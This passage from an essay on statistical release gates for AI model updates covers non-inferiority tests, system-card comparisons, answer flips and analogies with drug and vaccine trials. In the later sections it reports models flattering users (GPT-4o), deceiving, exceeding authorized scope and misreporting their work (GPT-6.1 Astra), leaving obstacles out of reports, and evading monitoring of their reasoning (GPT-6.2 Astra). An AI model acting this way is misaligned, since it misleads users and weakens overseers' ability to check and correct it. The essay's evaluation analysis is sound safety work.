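| 0.8 | 23% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 40 |

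The average stays at two regressions per update, so positive correlation concentrates them in fewer updates. Using separate prompt sets makes false alarms independent, but true regressions remain correlated when one training change affects several behaviors. Trade-offs between behaviors can instead raise the probability that an update makes at least one behavior worse. If every update damaged exactly two of the 40 behaviors, chosen at random, each behavior would still have a 5% chance of regressing, but every update would cause a regression.

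The 5% also depends on the margin. If the true changes follow a normal distribution centered on zero, a 5% chance of losing more than 2 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For the same updates, a 1-point margin raises the chance to 21% per behavior, and nearly every update regresses on at least one behavior. A 4-point margin lowers the chance to 0.05% per behavior, and only about 2% of updates regress on any.

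With a margin of zero, any drop in any behavior fails the update, so almost any real change to a model would fail. If there are 40 independent behaviors and each has an even chance of falling, only about one update in a trillion would have no drop. Even if each behavior had a 90% chance of improving, just 1.5% of updates would have none.

### Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor

Developers publish some of the relevant results in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Opus 4.8 on many behaviors.

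This count covers the chapters on harmful requests, bias and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). It includes every behavior for which Anthropic printed a number for both models when tested without the consumer app's system prompt, the standing instructions that the app adds. For tests of hidden malicious instructions, it uses the success rate per attack attempt with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. It leaves out charts without printed numbers and a test of skill at running influence campaigns.

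This rule gives 24 comparisons. Opus 5 did better on 15, the same on 4 and worse on 5. In the consumer app, where Anthropic gives 14 comparisons, it did better on 7, the same on 3 and worse on 4.

Ten of the 24 comparisons have an interval for each model. The table shows the three of these that worsened and two that improved but have wide intervals. All rates are scored so that higher is better. The last two columns give the results of a harm test for any drop and a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Both tests assume that the printed intervals are 95% intervals and that the two models' results are independent.

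| Behavior | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Harm test detects a drop | Shown to be within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas | 97.5% | 96.3% | yes | yes |
| Risky requests about disordered eating | 97.7% | 96.9% | yes | yes |
| Child safety, long conversations | 89% | 86% | no | no |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 61% | 69% | no | no |
| Election integrity, long conversations | 90% | 91% | no | no |

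The drop on harmful requests is more than ten standard errors from zero, so it is not a false alarm. The drop on disordered eating has a p-value of about 1.5%, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

Seven of the ten comparisons pass the non-inferiority test. The three that fail are the long conversations, where the intervals are as wide as ±10 points. Even the 8-point gain on suicide and self-harm is too noisy to rule out a loss of 3 points. An intersection-union test would therefore block Opus 5 for lack of data, even though no regression has been proven. A paired analysis might narrow the intervals enough to change some of these results.

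The other two drops have no intervals. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious coding requests, down from 89.4%, and its social bias score was 2.0 points away from zero, up from 1.4.

A 2-point margin is also rather wide for such high rates. On harmful requests, the share of answers that gave harmful help rose from 2.5% to 3.7%, an increase of nearly half. The drop may also be larger in some policy areas than the average suggests. Anthropic tests 16 areas and attributes most of the loss to illegal substances and disordered eating. If the areas count equally, an average loss of 1.1 points means a total loss of 18 points, and disordered eating seems to account for less than 1 of those points. Anthropic reports no separate rate for illegal substances, but the loss there could be far more than 2 points.

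The card describes some behaviors from the worked example only in words. Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but states slightly more false facts, which can happen if a model admits ignorance less often. Anthropic's automated audit found its tone slightly more condescending. Opus 5 gives in to users' mistaken claims, a form of flattery, less often than most recent models. The false facts and the condescension would add two small regressions to the count, but the card gives no numbers to compare with a margin.

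### GPT-6 Astra and tests built from old failures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of OpenAI's tests with challenging prompts, and improved in all six categories of safety for users under 18. Resistance to hidden malicious instructions rose from 96.2% to 99.8%.

However, Astra did worse on hateful requests that include images. OpenAI describes this drop as not statistically significant, which doesn't show that it is small. The other decline OpenAI found was in monitorability, which refusal tests alone would not have shown. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes misbehavior harder to detect.

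The choice of prompts favors the new model, because OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The incumbent gives relatively few good answers on such prompts, so the test is better at detecting improvements than regressions. If the incumbent failed every prompt, no candidate could do worse. The evidence for some of Opus 5's improvements has a similar weakness, because the attacker in its coding test had practiced on earlier models. A release gate also needs prompts that the incumbent handles well.

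A recorded change can also come from the test itself. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Right answers that become wrong

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared individual answers instead of averages across successive versions of small open models. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment, so random sampling did not affect the results.

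The main comparison covers five updates and six benchmarks: two each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a separate case because the new model was so much stronger. The table shows the range over the five updates. The flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong.

| Benchmark | Change in average accuracy, points | Flip rate |
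|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

Only one of the 30 averages fell, by 0.6 points, but some answers flipped in every comparison. A rule that allowed no flips would have blocked all five updates.

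An average can hold steady because gains replace losses. Let p be the share of questions the old version gets right, l the share of those answers that become wrong, and g the share of its wrong answers that become right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × g − p × l

Only one average fell, for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The old version got 951 right, and the new one got 277 of those wrong, a flip rate of 29%. The new version also corrected about 259 of the old version's 2,049 wrong answers, or 12.6%. The formula gives a change in the average of 0.683 × 0.126 − 0.317 × 0.291, or −0.6 points.

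Many of these flips probably involve questions on which the model was close to guessing, so that a slight change in its parameters was enough to change its answer. On GPQA, guessing gives 25% and the older models got only about 30% right, so some of the lost answers must have been lucky. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated where the old model had low confidence. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming, so near-guesses don't explain all the flips.

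The Llama update would narrowly pass a non-inferiority test on MMLU-Pro with a 2-point margin. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, the lower bound on the change is −1.9. Passing is the correct result if the behavior is defined as the average over that kind of question, but it doesn't protect a customer who relies on one of the 277 lost answers. If the flips are concentrated in a recognizable kind of prompt, the developer should make that kind a separate behavior. Otherwise, there is no regression for the gate to detect.

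Flips also increase the number of prompts the gate needs. The two Llama versions differ in score on about 18% of the questions, twice the 9% in the worked example. At that rate, the developer would need about 8,000 prompts per behavior instead of 4,008.

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which answers would flip, so that a system could send risky questions back to the old model. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly. It ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. In real use, nobody knows which old answers were right, so the prediction has to cover all questions. The figure then fell to 59% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from random ranking. Measures of how much the two versions differ helped more on hard mathematics and programming, but none worked for every update.

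The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version in three cases. In the best case, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the signal that compared the versions repaired similar shares, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly because the system also lost correct answers from the new version. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

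### Changes in output format

Benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong can miss changes that break a customer's software. *Test Before You Deploy* describes an exploratory comparison of seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts, with three to five runs each. The prompts covered login security, checks on user input, and structured output such as JSON.

The database and login functions stayed stable, while the JSON tasks changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that required processing a list. Some models returned empty JSON because of security concerns, which one customer might consider an improvement and another a fault.

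The comparison gives no failure rates or intervals, and with 25 prompts a single changed result moves the average by 4 points. Some comparisons pair small and large models rather than successive versions. The researchers suspected a silent change at the provider when a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. But they also saw answers to the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure equally well.

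Some changes in format are larger. *Test Before You Deploy* cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This 42-point drop would exceed any sensible margin, and a test would need very few prompts to detect it.

### The assumed 5% and independence

The records are compatible with a 5% chance of a regression beyond the margin, but they don't establish it. None of the 30 averages in the study by Sheng and Lu fell by more than 2 points. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, none would fall that far 21% of the time, and chances of up to about 9.5% per average are also compatible with the result. These averages come from capability tests, on which developers actively try to improve. One of the 24 comparisons for Opus 5 shows a drop of more than 2 points, which is within the noise.

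The evidence against independence is stronger. All five of Opus 5's refusal rates on harmless single requests improved, while two of its five rates on harmful ones worsened and three stayed the same. The five pairs overlap somewhat, but the pattern suggests that a single shift toward answering more requests moved the two groups in opposite directions. Large gains also seem to occur together. In the study by Sheng and Lu, the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised every benchmark by at least 7 points, while the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised none by more than 7.5.

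The chance of a regression probably also varies by behavior, as the JSON tasks suggest, but this has less effect on the chance of at least one regression. If eight behaviors each had a 20% chance and the other 32 each had a 1.25% chance, the average would still be 5%, and the chance of at least one regression would be 89% instead of 87%.

A larger problem is that system cards cover only released models, and developers choose which behaviors to report. Suppose half of all candidates regress, and the developer stops nine out of ten of those and releases the rest. Only about 9% of the released models would then have a regression. Someone planning a gate needs the 50% rate among all candidates, which outsiders can't see.

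A developer can estimate how often an update makes some behavior worse from its own records, provided it keeps the results of rejected candidates. Counting observed drops beyond the margin gives too high a figure, because noise spreads the results out. Subtracting the variance of the noise first corrects for this. For example, suppose the observed changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.8. The true changes then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² − 0.8²), or about 1.3 points. If they are roughly normal, the chance of a true drop of more than 2 points is about 6% per behavior, compared with 9% for an observed drop of that size. The developer can also use the records to find which behaviors tend to fall together, and so estimate the share of candidates with at least one regression without assuming independence.

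## The rule in drug approval, online experiments and AI releases

Regulators have long required some drugs to pass all of several tests, and Spotify applies a similar rule to changes in its app. AI developers publish less about how they decide on releases, but enough is known about three decisions at OpenAI to compare them with an intersection-union test.

### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

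For some diseases, regulators accept that a drug works only if it improves two or more separate outcomes. The FDA calls these co-primary endpoints, and its October 2022 guidance gives migraine as an example. A company can show that a migraine drug works by showing that, two hours after the dose, it raises both the share of patients without headache pain and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light.

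Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance, the company tests each endpoint at the usual 5% level, with no correction for the number of endpoints. Some statisticians had suggested raising the level to 6% or 7% to recover lost power, but the FDA calls this "not acceptable."

The FDA's remedy for low power is a larger trial. With two independent endpoints, each needs about 90% power for the trial to have 80% overall. It also advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the additional ones are clinically very important.

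Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007) listed the disorders for which regulators had required co-primary endpoints in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*. They wrote for an expert team sponsored by PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, and most of them worked for drug companies, which would benefit from an easier rule.

| Co-primary endpoints required | Examples |
|---|---|
| Two | Alzheimer's disease, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, fracture healing, skin aging, male pattern baldness, organ transplantation |
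| Three or more | Migraine, sleep disorders, osteoarthritis, acne, glaucoma |
| Often ten or more | Vaccines |

The usual number of endpoints is therefore two to four, with vaccines as the main exception. Glaucoma trials also have more, but their nine endpoints are closely related because all are eye pressure readings, taken at three times of day in three different weeks.

A second endpoint sometimes serves as a check on the first. Men with an enlarged prostate often get up at night to urinate, and this counts in the standard symptom score. A sleeping pill would probably improve the score without treating the prostate, so regulators also want to see better urine flow. Similarly, measuring false refusals provides a check on measuring unsafe compliance, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests.

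Offen and colleagues hoped that regulators would accept a moderately higher significance level for each test. At a workshop with the FDA in 2004, participants pointed out that a company could then add endpoints just to get a higher level. Offen and colleagues replied that such additions should not qualify for an adjustment. A model developer would have the same incentive, because if the level rose with the number of behaviors, a team could make the flattery test easier by adding behaviors on which the candidate was sure to pass.

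One of their proposals, like Patel's, restricts the null hypothesis to realistic cases. They found that this barely changes the threshold in trials with more than 50 patients per group. It would not change the threshold in a test with thousands of prompts per behavior.

### From two endpoints to forty

The same calculation works for any number of endpoints. Offen and colleagues calculate that nine independent endpoints need 1.96 times as many patients as one endpoint, for 80% joint power at a one-sided level of 2.5%. By the same formula, 40 endpoints would need about 2.6 times as many. But drug trials measure all the endpoints on the same patients, so the results are correlated, which raises joint power. In the trials that Offen and colleagues knew, correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. If nine tests have 80% power each, joint power is 40% at a correlation of 0.5 and 58% at 0.8. It is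 about 13% if the tests are independent, as they are when a developer uses a separate prompt set for each behavior.

It is less clear that the reasons for the rule carry over. Co-primary endpoints are outcomes a drug is supposed to improve, but most of the 40 behaviors aren't supposed to change in an update, which makes them more like side effects. The FDA guidance covers side effects only if the company has planned formal tests of them. Offen and colleagues describe weighing benefits against risks as a broader assessment that includes many safety outcomes. So drug approval offers little precedent for requiring proof of non-inferiority on everything a trial measures.

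The closest match to testing an AI update for regressions may be the study of whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. Offen and colleagues describe a 2004 draft international guideline under which researchers compare the drug with a placebo at several times after the dose, measuring the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle. The drug passes only if it is non-inferior to the placebo, within a preset margin, at every time point. This is an intersection-union test, although all its parts measure the same safety property.

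Drug developers mostly deal with long lists of endpoints by shortening them. Offen and colleagues first recommend finding a single primary endpoint. If several remain, they should be interchangeable. For example, a drug with p-values of 0.01 on one endpoint and 0.06 on the other should get the same verdict if the two values are swapped. If doctors would judge the two cases differently, the endpoints are not equally important. A model developer can apply the same check to any two behaviors. Someone who would block a candidate for weak evidence on unsafe compliance, but not for equally weak evidence on tone, should give tone a wider margin or a lower tier.

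Regulators can also approve a narrower claim. Offen and colleagues report that the FDA was willing to allow a claim of managing the pain of fibromyalgia (a chronic pain disorder) for a drug that worked on pain alone, and a claim of treating fibromyalgia for a drug that also improved other aspects of the disorder. Releasing an AI update only to customers who depend solely on certified behaviors would be similar.

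Another way to avoid separate tests is to judge each patient on all the outcomes at once, which the FDA calls a multi-component endpoint. In migraine, a patient would count as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom were gone. A developer could likewise count an answer to a customer as good only if it is both correct and courteous. This needs only one test, but it can hide a trade-off. If a candidate gives more correct answers but fewer courteous ones, the share of answers that are both may stay the same.

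### Vaccines with ten or more endpoints

Vaccine trials are the best guide to handling long lists of endpoints. A pneumococcal vaccine protects against several serotypes (variants of the same bacterium), and trials measure the antibody response to each one. Offen and colleagues note that a vaccine must often succeed on all endpoints, but several pneumococcal trials have had more lenient criteria.

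*Immunogenicity of alternative ten-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine schedules in infants* compared two doses with three in Ho Chi Minh City. The researchers would call the two-dose schedule non-inferior if at least seven of the ten serotypes passed, and eight did. For the other two, a smaller share of infants reached the protective antibody level after two doses than after three.

The seven-of-ten rule is far easier to pass. If ten independent tests have 80% power each, a schedule that is as good passes all ten 11% of the time and at least seven 88% of the time. But the seven-of-ten rule needs a correction that the all-must-pass rule doesn't. Suppose six serotypes respond very well and four are exactly at the margin. If each test uses the usual 2.5% level, at least one of the four will pass by luck about 10% of the time, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that seven serotypes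 are non-inferior.

*Immunogenicity and Safety of a Novel 13-Valent Pneumococcal Vaccine* reports a trial with 1,040 infants that compared a new vaccine with an older one covering seven serotypes. The new vaccine failed to show non-inferiority on one of the seven after the first series of doses, but the researchers still reached a favorable conclusion.

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Routine Childhood Immunization* compares a vaccine against 20 serotypes with a rival product. It reports that the vaccine missed the non-inferiority objective on six serotypes in an infant trial with a margin of 10 percentage points. For serotype 3, the whole confidence interval was below −10 points, so the trial showed a regression beyond the margin. The other five apparently failed because the data were inconclusive.

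*Immunogenicity of a 20-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Versus a 13-Valent Vaccine* combined the results of infant trials and found that the 20-valent vaccine produced weaker responses than the older 13-valent vaccine to the 13 serotypes they share. It concluded that the new vaccine still met the World Health Organization's criteria for non-inferiority, perhaps because the analysis combined several trials. The new vaccine also covers seven more serotypes. The FDA licensed it for infants in April 2023.

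An intersection-union test on every serotype would have rejected the two-dose schedule and both vaccines. Three pneumococcal examples can't represent all vaccine trials, but they suggest that people become more flexible when the list is long and the benefits are large. Flexibility is also easier to defend for a vaccine than for a language model, because each child gets both the weaker responses and the extra protection, while a model update may hurt one customer and help another.

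Experience with two to four endpoints therefore supports the error guarantee and the sample size formula for 40 behaviors, but it doesn't show that an organization can tolerate a strict 40-part release test for years.

### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

Online platforms test a product change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Spotify's *What is an Inferiority Test?*, a lesson for users of its testing platform, gives app startup time, crash rate and streaming quality as examples of guardrails, metrics that a change must not worsen.

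Spotify adds harm tests to its non-inferiority tests because a non-inferiority test needs a margin, and a team that has just begun to measure something may not know how large a drop it can accept. Spotify advises teams to start with harm tests, which find obvious damage, and to move on to non-inferiority tests once they know their metrics well enough to set margins.

The harm tests also cover metrics other than guardrails, and Schultzberg and colleagues use them to find bugs and badly configured features. A model developer could reasonably start with harm tests for new behaviors that have no margin yet.

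Spotify states that 42% of its experiments are rolled back after guardrail metrics detect regressions. It doesn't say which years the figure covers, how many guardrails the experiments had or how many of the alarms were false. The number of false alarms matters because if an experiment tests ten independent guardrails for harm at the 5% level each, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 40% of the time.

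Spotify's own advice to users, by contrast, is that the false positive rate on guardrails typically needs no adjustment, because a false alarm leads only to some investigation. Under the rule of Schultzberg and colleagues, which keeps the total level of these tests small, false alarms would be rare and most of the 42% would be real regressions, but without adjustment many could be noise. Either way, the figure comes from product changes at one company and is weak evidence of how often a model update makes something worse.

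Teams have a strong reason to leave out a guardrail that needs a large sample. In an online experiment, all the metrics come from the same users, so the metric that needs the most users determines the size of the experiment. Suppose four guardrails need 100,000 users each and a fifth, noisier one needs 800,000. Adding the fifth makes the experiment eight times as large, and if users arrive at a steady rate, the team may have to wait eight times as long to release its change. This helps explain the earlier finding of Schultzberg and colleagues that experimenters hesitate over such metrics.

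Using a separate prompt set for each behavior weakens this pressure. If tone has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.3, it needs about 11,100 prompts instead of 4,008, but the other 39 behaviors need no more than before. The pressure remains if people grade the answers, because 11,100 prompts produce 22,200 answers to read.

Small losses also add up on online platforms. Spotify warns that hundreds of experiments can each cause the same tiny regression without any triggering an alert. It addresses this by tracking guardrail metrics across experiments over time, which serves the same purpose as comparing each new model with a fixed reference.

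### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it flattered users. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an online experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

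OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying the problem. An intersection-union test on the behaviors that OpenAI did measure might have passed the update too, because the test's 5% cap on false releases covers only the behaviors on its list.

The online experiment was a poor substitute for the missing evaluation because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had helped weaken the main signal that limited flattery. User ratings could therefore improve while the model became more flattering.

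Even a small prompt set might have stopped the release. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a non-inferiority test with 100 flattery prompts would block a candidate with a true drop of 10 points almost every time. It would also block an unchanged candidate about 84% of the time, so it would be a bad permanent gate. We don't know how large GPT-4o's drop was.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the online experiments looked good. Several behaviors that had been advisory would now be blocking. But the decision still depends on judgment, and without margins or error levels nobody can calculate how often a regression will get through.

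### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

By September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was measuring far more. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The contents list of Astra's system card also shows separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users.

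On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to users.

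Unlike with GPT-4o, internal tests found these faults before release, and OpenAI kept the older model in service. An intersection-union test is supposed to produce this outcome. But OpenAI has not published its threshold, whether it is a margin below GPT-6 Astra or a fixed standard, or how much noise it allows for. Jain also said there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment, which sounds more like a judgment than a fixed rule.

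A formal test for staying within scope would not need many tasks. If the incumbent never oversteps, the developer can show that the candidate oversteps less than 2% of the time by running 149 tasks without a violation. A candidate that oversteps on 2% of tasks would pass this test only 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹). If the plan allows one violation, the test needs 236 tasks. The tasks would have to be independent and resemble real work, which may be harder to achieve than running enough of them.

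OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after shelving 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model also had regressions. In a test summary quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

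Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception," so the company clearly measures this behavior. It may have judged the new regression small enough to accept, and 6.2 may be much better than 6.1 on this behavior. If OpenAI published its margin, outsiders could tell whether it applied the same standard in September and November.

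OpenAI also found that both new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than before, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. thezvi considers this a partial fix. Such a fix calls for retesting every behavior, including false refusals, on fresh prompts.

The table compares the three decisions.

| Decision | Failing behavior measured before the decision | Margin | Basis |
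|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update released, April 2025 | Not in the release process | None | Judgment, with more weight on good overall results |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Yes | None published | Test results against an unpublished bar |
| GPT-6.2 Astra released, November 2026 | Yes | None published | Not published; OpenAI reported the regressions |

OpenAI uses formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Unlike a non-inferiority margin, these thresholds concern what a model can do, regardless of what its predecessor could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards after the model had crossed these thresholds.

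### Release gates published in 2026

Researchers have proposed more exact rules than developers describe, and these differ first in how they treat noise. *Test Before You Deploy* and the *Risk-based test framework* both become point-estimate gates if a team only compares the observed scores with a threshold. Kübler and colleagues account for noise, but with a harm test. Zhang and colleagues require a lower confidence bound within the margin on every behavior, which is the full intersection-union test. Balachandran also uses confidence bounds, but his proofs don't cover behaviors such as flattery and tone.

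They also correct for different things. Zhang and colleagues correct for the number of candidates, Balachandran for the number of releases, Lonkar for the number of attempts, and *Where Did the Update Go?* for reuse of one test set. Zhang and colleagues use the number of behaviors only to calculate how many prompts the test needs.

No AI developer is publicly known to require a non-inferiority test on every behavior before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic compare many rates with those of earlier models in their system cards, but these comparisons are not release rules, and neither company is known to have published margins for the rates. A developer may have a stricter private rule. Spotify's rule is the closest known to be in regular use, but it applies to guardrails that people choose for a product change, not to everything the platform could measure.

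The amount of testing probably isn't the only reason for the absence. The worked example needs about 320,000 answers from the two models together, which is a lot for human graders to read but seems manageable for behaviors that a program can score. Margins may be the bigger obstacle. A developer that publishes a margin of 2 points on unsafe compliance openly says that it would release a model that helps with up to 2 more harmful requests in every 100. A developer that promises only a high standard also accepts some drop, but doesn't have to say how large.
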